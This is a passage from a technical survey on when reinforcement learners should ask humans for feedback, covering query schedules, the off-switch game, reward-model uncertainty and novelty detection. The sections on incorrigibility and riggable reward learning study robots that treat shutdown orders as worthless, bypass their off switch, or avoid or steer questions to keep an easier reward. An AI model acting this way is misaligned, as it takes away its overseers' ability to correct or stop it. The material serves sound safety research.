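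*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the calculation with a simpler rule, in which the agent asks for help when its learning stalls or its results get worse. This rule depends on an accurate measure of progress, which a reward model cannot provide once the agent has begun to exploit it.

### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

A robot can't always get an answer immediately. Its owner may be asleep, or it may have to go to another room to ask. In a monitored Markov decision process, a separate part of the world called the monitor determines whether the agent can see its reward, and the agent's actions can affect the monitor.

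*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which has a cost. An optimistic agent overestimates both coins equally, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. Because it never sees the reward, it never corrects its estimate, and it takes the same coin every time.

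Parisi and colleagues separated exploring from collecting reward. At each step t, their agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often. If log t / N exceeds a threshold, where N is the number of times it has tried that pair, the agent heads for the pair by a route it has learned without using rewards. Otherwise it does what seems best. It was the only method tested that found the best behaviour in the vast majority of runs across all the environments and monitors. The agent keeps exploring forever, but the number of visits each pair needs grows only with the logarithm of time. If the owner's wishes changed late in the agent's life, it would therefore probably be as slow to notice as a learner on the 1/t schedule.

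*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) extends the problem to rewards that the agent can never see. An optimistic agent would keep trying to see them forever, so the paper's agent assumes the worst about any reward it has not yet observed. Because this pessimism could make it give up too soon, it devotes some episodes purely to looking for unseen rewards. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it estimates the chance of seeing it as at most 1 − e^(−β/n). With β = 5, this limit falls from 63% after five failures to 10% after 50 and 1% after 500, so the agent has less and less reason to keep trying.

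This agent beat the method from Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the other five. Kazemipour and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how many steps the agent spends doing badly. The limit grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so an owner who answers one question in 20 could slow the learning about twentyfold. The researchers describe deciding when to give up looking as an optimal stopping problem that leaves room for better solutions.

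### Asking for a while, then never again

In a bandit whose rewards never change, the best plan is to ask for some number of rounds and then stop for good. Krueger and colleagues argue that if the agent doesn't ask now, it will have the same information in the next round but one round fewer in which to use an answer, so a question that isn't worth asking now will be worth even less later. A lifelong learner that discounts future rewards has no last round, but it also stops for good, because after declining to ask it faces exactly the same decision again. In problems with many states, an agent may still sensibly wait to ask until it reaches a state where it must choose between paths.

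The argument fails if the reward can change, because the agent's information then goes out of date while it waits. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the owner wants the bedroom window either open or shut at night, and on any day there is a probability h = 0.01 that this wish flips. A night with the window wrong costs L = 1, and a question costs c = 2. The robot asks every τ days. Soon after an answer, the chance that the wish has changed is about h for each day that has passed, so the average daily cost is approximately

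c/τ + hLτ/2

This is lowest when τ = √(2c / (hL)), or 20 days. An exact calculation, which allows for wishes that flip back, gives 23 days and a daily cost of 0.18. A robot that asked once and never again would eventually have the window wrong half the time, at a cost of 0.5 a day. When h = 0, the formula gives an infinite interval, which matches the rule of asking and then stopping.

More frequent changes justify more questions only up to a point. An answer can save at most L/(4h) before it goes out of date, so with these values the robot should stop asking if h is above 1/8. The robot also has to know h. If it believes that h is 0.0001, it asks about every 200 days, and its true daily cost more than doubles to 0.39. It will not notice the mistake between questions, because it calculates that asking sooner isn't worthwhile.

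### An agent that is sure and wrong

One safety objection is that the agent computes the value of an answer from its own beliefs. If it is confidently wrong, it will assign little value to asking, even though that is when people most need it to ask.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a small version of the problem. A robot has a plan worth U to a person, and doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is better than the robot's next best choice by

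Δ = min(average gain from good plans, average loss from bad plans)

where each average counts the other kind of plan as zero. This is never negative, for the same reason that free information is never harmful. If U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, then Δ is the smaller of 8 and 4. The robot expects 8 from waiting and only 4 from acting at once.

The less the robot doubts its plan, the less reason it has to wait. If it puts the chance of a bad plan at 0.001, Δ is 0.02, and it would act alone if the cost of asking were any higher. Human error can also lead it to act alone, even when asking is free. If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, this robot does better, by its own estimate, bypassing the switch whenever it puts the chance of a bad plan below about 2.6%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this can be right, since a car taking a toddler to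 preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain.

In the game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Alignment researchers call the general problem "fully updated deference". The agent defers because the person knows something it doesn't, so once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people, deferring has no more value to it. That does no harm if its final beliefs are right. But if it never considered the true reward as a possibility, it will settle on a wrong one, and further protests will not change its mind because it believes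 it has already accounted for them.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through such a case. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to a person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The safe alternative is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot believes that the action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers the action whatever θ is, and it calculates that an order to shut down has no value as information. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would be better off without the robot.

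Carey's example depends on an outright error, and the theorems about deference do hold for a robot with correct beliefs. But people want a working off switch mainly in case the design contains errors. *Human Control* (2023) finds that a robot that learns preferences obeys shutdown orders under restrictive conditions, but can often fail to obey otherwise. One of these conditions is that the robot can work out the person's values with certainty.

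### Learners that can choose what they learn

In the cases so far, the agent's questions revealed a reward that was already fixed. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents whose questions help determine the reward. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if answers only reveal facts about the world that the agent can't alter. They call it unriggable, a weaker condition, if the agent's behaviour can't shift the learned reward on average.

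The weaker condition still allows manipulation. Suppose a coin toss assigns an agent a side in a chess game and the goal of making that side win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that whichever side it plays, its goal will be for the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains from the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

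In the main example, a child asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer decides which. Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a grid on which money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every step subtracts 0.1. In one experiment, the agent already knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its reward remained an even mixture of the two until it asked. It went straight to the money without asking and scored 4.9 under that mixture. Under the doctor's reward, which was the correct one, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

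Even with no penalty for asking, a question would have lowered the agent's own forecast from 4.9 to 0.9, so the answer had negative value to it. Ordinary information can't have negative value, apart from any penalty for asking, because the agent can ignore it, but this answer would have replaced an easy goal with a harder one. In another experiment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the agent walked to the mother to get an answer it already knew. Such a learner asks only when it expects a favorable answer, so its own estimate of an answer's value can't be used to trigger questions.

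### Replies to the objection

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should give the agent an accurate account of its own uncertainty. Adding extra doubt for safety makes the agent less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. It also helps if a lifelong learner assumes a realistic chance that people will change their minds, because it then never finishes updating. This is why the robot with the window keeps asking. But it asks only about changes that its model can represent, and Carey argues that a safe agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute.

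The agent can also test its model of people. Carey describes a proposal by Milli and others in which the agent at first does whatever the person suggests, then checks how well its model predicts those suggestions. This would catch some faults, but Carey points out that people still couldn't correct the agent for any kind of fault the test doesn't cover.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual definition of reward for learners that influence their own reward. The reward becomes whatever the mother would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy of going to ask her. The agent then gains nothing by avoiding the question, and in the experiment it went directly to the stethoscope. The designers have to settle the definition in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while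 it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This remedy suits a lifelong learner poorly because its owners need to be able to change their minds.

Carey prefers to rely on one small, verified component instead of the agent's whole system of beliefs. If the robot is hard-wired to obey a shutdown order, the person in the example can get an average result of 0.9 despite the faulty robots. A designer could treat questions similarly, with a separate component that sends random audits regardless of how much the learner calculates an answer is worth. That component would also need protection. When Carey gave the hard-wired robot a way around the state in which the person could shut it down, the faulty version took it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down with as much as it expected to earn otherwise failed if the detour offered even a trivial extra reward.

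## Asking when the reward model is uncertain

A robot can ask for feedback whenever its reward model's prediction of how a person would judge a behaviour is uncertain. This is simpler than calculating what an answer is worth, which requires estimating how the robot would use the answer and how much it would lose by choosing wrongly. The usual measures of the reward model's uncertainty come from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner chooses which examples people label.

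### Pools and streams

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) distinguishes two forms of active learning. In the pool-based form, the learner ranks a stock of unlabelled cases by how informative they look and asks about the highest-ranked ones. In selective sampling, cases arrive in a stream, and the learner decides whether to ask about each one as it arrives. The robot that picks ten clips from a day's recordings uses the pool-based form, while the robot holding a hot pan uses selective sampling.

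Only the robot with the stream has to decide when to ask. The robot with the pool asks ten questions every evening, even after a day when it was sure of everything. Its uncertainty measure only has to rank the cases correctly, so it would choose the same ten if every score were halved. The robot with the stream compares each score with a threshold, so the size of the scores matters too. If the scores shrink as the reward model learns, a threshold that produced ten questions a day in the first month may produce none in the third year. Most experiments on uncertain reward models use pools, so they test whether a measure finds informative questions, but not whether a threshold on that measure would keep working.

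### Disagreement and information gain

The most common measure relies on an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random settings or learn from different samples of the answers. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, count votes. If a fraction p of the models predict that the owner will prefer clip A, the disagreement is

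p(1 − p)

With five models, a 3–2 split gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, a 4–1 split gives 0.16, and a unanimous vote gives 0. A robot with a threshold of 0.2 would ask only about 3–2 splits. With three models, as Christiano and colleagues used, the only possible scores are 0 and 0.22, so the designer could not tune the threshold.

Counting votes ignores how sure each model is. Expected information gain takes this into account by using entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a yes-or-no prediction. For a probability q, the entropy is H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q). It is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The information gain from asking is then

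H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

The table compares two questions on which five models split 3–2.

| Predicted probabilities that the owner prefers A | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.69 bits |
| 0.53, 0.52, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.001 bits |

In the top row, the models make firm predictions that conflict, so any answer is strong evidence against some of them. In the bottom row, every model predicts a close call, so an answer would hardly favour any of them. The variance of the predicted probabilities, another common measure, also separates the two questions, at 0.19 for the top row and 0.0003 for the bottom row.

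### A test based on confidence width

Ji and colleagues designed a rule for when to ask for feedback as situations arrive one at a time, and proved a limit on how many questions the learner asks under it. In each round, the learner sees a situation, picks two possible actions, and decides whether to ask a person which is better. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed and noise, but the learner doesn't know the weights.

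The test depends on x, the difference between the two actions' features. The learner keeps a matrix Σ, which starts as λ times the identity matrix and gains the term xxᵀ after each question. The confidence width of a new pair is

√(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

and the learner asks only if this exceeds a threshold Γ. The width is large when few earlier questions compared actions that differed in the same way. Suppose that the robot's options always differ by one unit in a single feature, and that λ = 1. After n questions about speed, the width for another question about speed is 1/√(n + 1). With Γ = 0.1, the robot asks 99 questions about speed and then stops. With ten features, it asks 990 questions in all. In general, the number of questions is at most of order d/Γ², apart from logarithms.

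The threshold has to be low enough that the learner makes no mistakes when it doesn't ask. The error in the estimated reward difference between two actions is at most β times the width, where β grows like √d. Let Δ be the smallest amount by which any action that isn't the best falls short of the best. If 2βΓ is less than Δ, an action taken without asking falls short by less than Δ, so it must be the best one. This requires Γ to be proportional to Δ/√d, and substituting that into d/Γ² gives a limit of order

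d²/Δ²

With ten features and a smallest gap of 0.1, the limit is 10,000 questions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With a gap of 0.01, it is a million. The limit doesn't depend on how many rounds the learner acts for.

The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that no gap is smaller than Δ. The designer also has to know Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values if it is unknown, but a robot already at work in a home cannot start over to test each one.

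This test also causes a problem for a lifelong learner because the width depends on which questions the learner has asked, not on the answers. If the owner changes their mind about speed after the 99th question, the width stays below the threshold and the robot never asks about speed again.

### Ties and noisy answers

A cruder rule is to ask whenever the reward model's prediction is close to 50%. This measures total uncertainty, which mixes epistemic uncertainty with noise in people's answers. Suppose the owner doesn't care whether the blue bowls or the white ones go in front, and picks at random when asked. A good reward model will predict 50% both before the first answer and after the thousandth. A robot that asks whenever the prediction is between 40% and 60% will keep asking about the bowls for as long as it runs.

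Information gain avoids this problem. If the robot starts by treating every preference probability as equally likely, the first answer about the bowls provides 0.28 bits. After 100 evenly split answers, the next one provides 0.007 bits, and the gain keeps falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, suspect that ties of this kind undermined the cruder rule in their experiments on summaries. The noise in people's judgements varied widely from pair to pair and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty.

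Close calls can still be worth asking about. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a learner that has to predict the preferred option correctly for every pair in a pool. For each pair it has a confidence interval for the difference in reward. An interval from 0.5 to 2.5 is wide, but it already settles which option is better. An interval from −0.1 to 0.3 is narrow and leaves the matter open. Their rule scores each pair by

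half the interval's width − size of the estimated difference

which gives −0.5 for the wide interval and 0.1 for the narrow one, so the learner asks about the narrow one.

Zhao and Jun analyse an example with d unrelated pairs, where one difference is a small number ε and all the others are 1. A rule based on width alone spreads its questions evenly across the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² questions. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, their rule needs 200 questions instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

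The analysis assumes that no two options are exactly tied. If two were, the interval for the difference in their rewards would always contain zero, so the agent would keep asking about them. An agent trying to maximize reward also has less reason to settle close calls than one trying to predict correctly, because choosing the worse of two options whose rewards differ by ε loses only ε each time.

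A simple precaution is to let people answer that they see no difference. One of the simulated teachers in B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, gives this answer when two clips earn nearly the same reward. On a four-legged walking task with 2,000 questions, choosing uncertain pairs led to more of these answers than other methods did, yet the agents trained this way earned more reward. A single "no difference" answer is enough to show that the two clips' total rewards should be close. If people had to pick a clip at random instead, it would take dozens of answers to establish this.

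### Comparisons with random choice

Any measure of uncertainty should at least beat picking questions at random. The most recent broad comparison is *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), which tested five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and dropout, which makes repeated predictions with one network while switching off random parts of it. The table shows its result alongside four earlier ones.

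| Study | Tasks | Answers | Result against random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots and Atari games | Simulated | Disagreement helped in about three-quarters of tasks and hurt in some |
| Lee and colleagues | Four-legged robot | Simulated | Disagreement and entropy both helped |
| Gleave and Irving | Judging summaries | Human | No measure helped significantly |
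| Shin and colleagues | Five control tasks | Simulated | Disagreement helped on four and hurt on one |
| Zhou and Biyik | Twelve control tasks | Simulated, with noise | Only information gain was at least as good with all five representations |

The three-quarters figure is Gleave and Irving's summary of the results. Christiano and colleagues call disagreement a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose questions by expected value of information. Their comparison used 700 answers per run for the robots and 5,500 for the games, with only three to five runs of each.

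The B-Pref result comes from ten runs, but all on one task. Entropy did surprisingly well there, given that the entropy of a single model's prediction can't separate ignorance from noise. This is probably because several of the simulated teachers always prefer the better clip, which leaves little noise to mistake for ignorance. A distance-based method, which spreads the questions over varied situations, did no better than random choice.

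Shin and colleagues first found that on many standard datasets of recorded behaviour, agents learned almost as well when every reward was zero, so these datasets could not be used to compare reward models. On the five tasks where the reward did matter, choosing questions by disagreement between ensemble members usually beat choosing them at random. The exception was a traffic task, where random questions scored 110 and disagreement scored 89, on a scale where the true reward gives 100, so the paper is wrong to conclude that disagreement beat random choice on all five tasks. When the researchers measured disagreement with dropout instead of an ensemble, it did worse than random choice on four of the five. Each figure averages only three runs. In a pilot with six people, the ensemble version again did best.

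Zhou and Biyik allowed 60 questions per task and ran each method 12 times. Their simulated people chose the better clip with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so they sometimes chose the worse one. This noise may be why information gain was more reliable than disagreement or entropy.

Ji and colleagues also adapted their method to language models, where nobody can write down the features. This version requests human feedback when the predicted rewards of two responses differ by less than a threshold. The printed formula has the inequality reversed, but their results show more requests at higher thresholds, as this rule implies. When the difference is large, the method trains the model on its own prediction as if a person had given it. The method requested answers for 32,000 of 62,000 comparisons and averaged 59.01 across six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for training on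 every answer. It scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on the other three.

The choice of questions doesn't seem to explain the higher average. Without the self-generated labels, the same trigger used 38,000 to 43,000 answers and scored at most 58.50. Ordinary training, stopped after 35,700 answers, scored 58.60. This matches Gleave and Irving's finding that uncertainty was little help in choosing questions for a language model.

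### Models that err alike

Gleave and Irving started with 92,858 pairs of summaries that people had already compared. Their learner repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the answer for the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096 answers. They tried choosing the pair whose prediction was closest to 50%, the pair with the highest variance across the ensemble, and the pair that a randomly picked ensemble member scored highest. Over five runs, none of these methods did significantly better than choosing at random.

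To find out why, they trained a model on all the human answers and used it in place of the people. Its probabilities were then correct by definition, so they could measure the exact error of each of the ensemble's predictions. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even the larger figure accounts for only 13% of the variation in error, so the variance gave little indication of which predictions were wrong. The predictions were still well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers the ensemble predicted with 80% confidence were right.

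Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar. Each began as a copy of one pretrained language model, with only its final layer set at random, and then trained on a random half of the comparisons. If the original model tends to confuse a summary's length with its accuracy, every copy can inherit the confusion. Write the error of member i as

b + eᵢ

where b is the part that all members share. The variance between members reflects only the spread of the eᵢ. If b is large and the eᵢ are small, the members agree closely on a wrong answer. Adding members gives a better estimate of the spread, but reveals nothing about b.

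They didn't test this explanation directly. Random questions may also be hard to beat on summarization, and the pool may have lacked the most informative pairs. They suggest training several smaller language models separately from the start, which would lose some of the benefit of a single large one. A household robot whose reward models all come from one pretrained network would face the same choice.

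Zhou and Biyik maintain a probability distribution over 200 numbers that describe the network's possible settings, and can draw as many reward models from it as they like instead of training each one separately. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, updates the distribution after each answer. The method learned about five times faster than an ensemble of five, partly because it uses only the latest answer instead of retraining on all the old ones. That would suit a lifelong learner, whose record of answers keeps growing. A Kalman filter can also model drift in the hidden quantity, so that uncertainty grows again between answers, although the main tests used fixed preferences.

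Although some methods predicted people's answers better than others, agents trained on the reward models from all five methods performed about equally well. None of the methods predicted well when the answers came from a crowd of people with differing preferences. Most of the experiments used tiny reward models, with two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models.

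### Acting to create a good question

A learner with a pool can choose any pair in it, but an agent that wants to compare two new behaviours has to carry them out first. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore build uncertainty into the agent's behaviour. In each round, their algorithm trains a new policy for a reward drawn at random around its best estimate, much as in Thompson sampling, then asks a person to compare one run of the new policy with one of the previous policy. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T. Because this version asks in every round, they add another that gathers runs in batches and picks informative pairs from them.

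The robot sometimes acts on a reward it has little reason to trust so that it has something useful to ask about. This is harmless in a simulator but could cause harm in a home.

Each question can also take much more of a person's time than a four-second clip. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulate an assistive robot whose user has to try each new setting for about two minutes before comparing it with the last. Their one-step lookahead rule picks the setting whose result should most reduce uncertainty about other settings the user might find hard to rank. Across 30 simulated users, it learned preferences from fewer trials than rules based on information gain alone. The method also gives recent trials more weight because users' bodies adapt to the robot, but what the simulated users wanted did not change.

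### Confident errors

All of these triggers depend on an uncertainty estimate that the learner computes from its own model, and the estimate can be the same for a confident mistake as for a familiar case. A threshold low enough to catch the mistake would also make the learner ask about all the familiar cases.

Even a well-calibrated model makes many confident mistakes. Suppose the reward model is 99% confident that the owner will approve of each of 50,000 actions the robot takes in a day. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the owner would object to about 500 of them, and the robot wouldn't ask about any of those 500.

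The measures miss such errors for different reasons. An ensemble misses an error that all its members share, and information gain computed from the same members misses it too. The confidence width assumes that the list of features is complete. If the owner cares about the smell of a cleaning product but smell isn't on the list, the width still shrinks with each question, as it would with a complete list.

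Training a reward model on its own labels can reinforce its confident errors. The threshold that Ji and colleagues used in their main experiment corresponds to a predicted probability of 82%. Even a calibrated model would mislabel 18% of the pairs just past that threshold, and training would then make it more confident in those labels. The damage may be small in a single training run, but a lifelong learner could keep reinforcing the same mistakes for years.

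Reinforcement learning steers the agent towards whatever the reward model overrates, so Gleave and Irving suggest using uncertainty to make the agent more cautious, for example by having it avoid behaviour on which the ensemble disagrees. This would discourage the agent from exploiting one member's error, but not an error that all the members share. It might even make behaviour that exploits a shared error more attractive, since all the members rate it highly.

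Random audits can still find these errors. If the owner would object to 1% of the actions the robot is confident about, randomly auditing 20 confident actions a day will turn up one bad action every five days on average.

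## Asking when something is new or has changed

An agent can guard against a reward model's confident errors by ignoring the model's confidence and checking whether people have judged similar situations before. Novelty is the distance between a situation and those the agent has had feedback on, so the agent can measure it from a single situation. A distribution shift is a lasting change, so detecting one takes a series of situations or answers. A household robot may need to ask only a question or two when its owner has twenty guests for one evening, but it may need to replace hundreds of old answers when the owner has a baby.

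### Three measures of novelty

The simplest measure is a count of how often the agent has had feedback in the present state. Cameras and sensors almost never give the same readings twice, so the agent first has to group similar states. SimHash, a standard method, multiplies the list of readings s by a fixed random matrix A with n rows and keeps only the signs:

code(s) = sign(A s)

States with the same code share a count. Two states separated by an angle of θ degrees get the same code with probability (1 − θ/180)^n. States 10° apart share a code 63% of the time with n = 8, but only 16% of the time with n = 32, so a higher n makes more states count as new. SimHash codes don't depend on a state's overall size, so doubling every reading leaves the code unchanged.

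An agent can also judge how new a state is without sorting states into groups, by measuring its distance to the nearest states in the agent's record of feedback. Usually a neural network first turns each state into a list of numbers called an embedding. A common threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances between familiar states. Five percent of familiar states exceed it, so the household robot would ask 2,880 unnecessary questions a day. Keeping these below ten a day would require a threshold around the 99.98th percentile, and the robot would need thousands of recorded states to estimate it. Under further assumptions, a distance test can have a proven guarantee, which a later section covers.

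An out-of-distribution score comes from a model trained only on familiar situations. Deep SVDD, for example, trains a neural network to place familiar situations close to a central point, then scores a new situation by its distance from that point. This spares the robot from searching a growing record of past feedback, but it has to retrain the network as more situations become familiar.

### Novelty in place of a schedule

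In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) used visit counts to decide both when to ask for feedback and how much to ask for. Their agent knows its reward but has to learn which states are unsafe. For example, a self-driving car can measure its travel time, but nobody can write down every kind of dangerous overtaking. An evaluator watches a recorded run and marks each segment as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe, and as safe otherwise. The agent gives every state its segment's label and trains a classifier on these labels. A safe state that sometimes appears in unsafe segments gets conflicting labels, but the classifier tends to get it right as more labels arrive.

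A state is novel if no earlier feedback covers its SimHash code, and a run is novel if it contains at least e novel states, where the designer chooses e. After each round, the agent shows the evaluator every novel run and no others. Chirra and colleagues compared this with showing runs chosen at random and runs on which the classifier's predictions had the highest entropy. They tried both alternatives with the same number of questions in every round and with a number that fell as 1/t. Choosing by entropy did better than choosing at random, and the falling schedule did better than the uniform one, but choosing by novelty did better than all four combinations. It used about 1,950 questions on average, compared with a budget of 2,000 for the others.

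The evidence is thin, because each method was tested only three times and the feedback came from a program that made no errors. It is also unclear why novelty did best. The novelty rule decided both how many questions to ask in each round and which runs to ask about, and no other method asked the same number of questions in each round but chose the runs at random. Some of the gain may therefore have come from timing alone. The falling schedule's success contrasts with the B-Pref experiments, where a uniform schedule did best, but the decaying schedule there fell much less steeply.

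Chirra and colleagues found that counting combinations of states and actions, instead of states alone, made the results worse. But a household robot that counts only states could ask for help too late. If it puts bleach in a familiar food cupboard, the action is new but the state isn't, so the robot wouldn't ask until the consequences looked unfamiliar.

### Why the questions run out

Under a novelty rule, the query rate falls without anyone scheduling the decline. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds of situation and the robot asks about each kind the first time it appears, the chance that it asks is about 37% at step 10,000 and about 0.7% at step 50,000. It can never ask more than 10,000 questions. Real situations vary in how common they are, which makes the decline slower. If the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k², the number of kinds the robot has met grows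 like √t, so its query rate falls like 1/√t. This is the same rate as the intermediate schedule in the earlier comparison of fixed schedules.

Unlike a fixed schedule, a novelty rule makes the robot ask more often again when it moves to another house. But if the owner changes their mind about familiar things, the robot still asks almost nothing. The designer could prevent this by making feedback expire. If each answer counted for only 90 days, a robot with 10,000 kinds of situation would ask an average of at most 111 questions a day, which would take the owner about seven minutes. This would in effect add a minimum rate, as with the falling schedules.

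### New but unimportant

Many new details, such as whether the curtains are open or the radio is on, don't affect what people want. Each irrelevant yes-or-no detail doubles the number of distinct states, so five of them turn 1,000 states into 32,000. A television in the background is worse because it keeps showing new images. The robot will ask about all of these unless its measure of novelty leaves them out.

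A large distance from familiar cases doesn't make a mistake much more likely. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as topics for customers' messages. It measured how well distance from familiar inputs separated wrong decisions from right ones across nine shifted test sets. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, distance scored 0.54 for the smaller of two models and 0.50 for the larger.

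One test set, made up of bank customers' messages with 77 possible topics, was unfamiliar to the models, and they often got it wrong. Another was unfamiliar but fairly easy, because "none of the above" was often the right answer. General-knowledge questions resembled the familiar data, yet the models gave confident wrong answers. A learner that asked for feedback whenever an input was far from the familiar data would therefore have asked about many correct decisions and missed many wrong ones. Some methods for high-stakes decisions weigh novelty against risk, which can at least avoid questions about situations that are new but harmless.

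### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar surroundings

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent had learned to go right, so it ignored the coin. During the test, it could ask a mentor for its next action. The mentor was another agent trained on the test levels.

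Five of the triggers made the agent ask when it was uncertain about its next action. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using the training levels, so that a threshold at the 20th percentile would make the agent ask in 20% of training steps. In the test levels, the agent asked in almost exactly the same share of steps, so the shift had barely affected its overall confidence. All five triggers improved its results, but the agent asked most of its questions at the far wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

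Deep SVDD did only slightly better using the screen image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better using the agent's internal representation of the image, although its questions didn't seem related to the coin. Asking at random beat all the uncertainty triggers and roughly matched the better version of Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions came earlier in the level, before the agent made its mistake.

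Much better timing was possible, as Trinh and colleagues showed by training controllers directly on the test levels to choose between the agent and the mentor at each step. These controllers beat every trigger and even the mentor playing alone. The controller that used the screen image asked for help in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The one that used the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin at all. If so, no novelty test that relies on this representation can detect a misplaced coin. A robot trained only in homes without children might similarly fail to detect that a toddler on the floor is something new.

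*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. Each step under the mentor's control carried a penalty, and the results were averaged over a range of penalties. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random with a well-chosen probability was among the most successful methods. Triggers based on the agent's confidence in its actions clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten environments. A controller trained in the test environment did substantially better than the best practical method in ten environments.

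A designer may have to choose a threshold for asking for help without access to the new environment. Danesh and colleagues chose theirs by running a test in the training environment, where a deliberately weakened copy of the agent asked the normal agent for help. Methods that used this test came first in 14 environments, and running a test in the real conditions instead made little difference in most of them. But designers need a rough idea of how badly the agent will do in the new environment, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't build a realistic test.

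A lifelong learner works in its test environment every day, so it could learn from experience there when to ask, as Danesh and colleagues point out. They tested only tasks that end, with simulated mentors and a fixed penalty per step, and left lifelong use as an open question. An agent that learns when to ask may also learn to ask when it expects a favorable answer, a problem raised earlier.

### Three sources of shift

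The household robot's situation can change because the world changes, because its own policy moves, or because people's judgements change.

The world changes when the owners buy an induction hob or have a baby. The robot's inputs then look different, so a run of high novelty scores can reveal the change, but the scores don't show whether the old answers are still true. In research on data streams, a change in the inputs alone is called virtual drift, and a change in the right answers for given inputs is called real drift. Aguiar and Cano (2024), in *Dynamic budget allocation for sparsely labeled drifting data streams*, warn that virtual drift can cause false alarms and unnecessary retraining.

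The robot's own policy also moves as it learns. The robot can measure this movement without asking anyone, because it can compute how likely its old and new policies are to produce any recorded behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues reweight old comparisons with these ratios, but a designer could also use them as a trigger. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that N weighted ones are worth:

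(w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

If 900 comparisons each have a weight of 0.1 and 100 each have a weight of 9.1, the thousand are equivalent to about 121 equally weighted comparisons. The robot could ask for new comparisons when this number falls below a chosen minimum.

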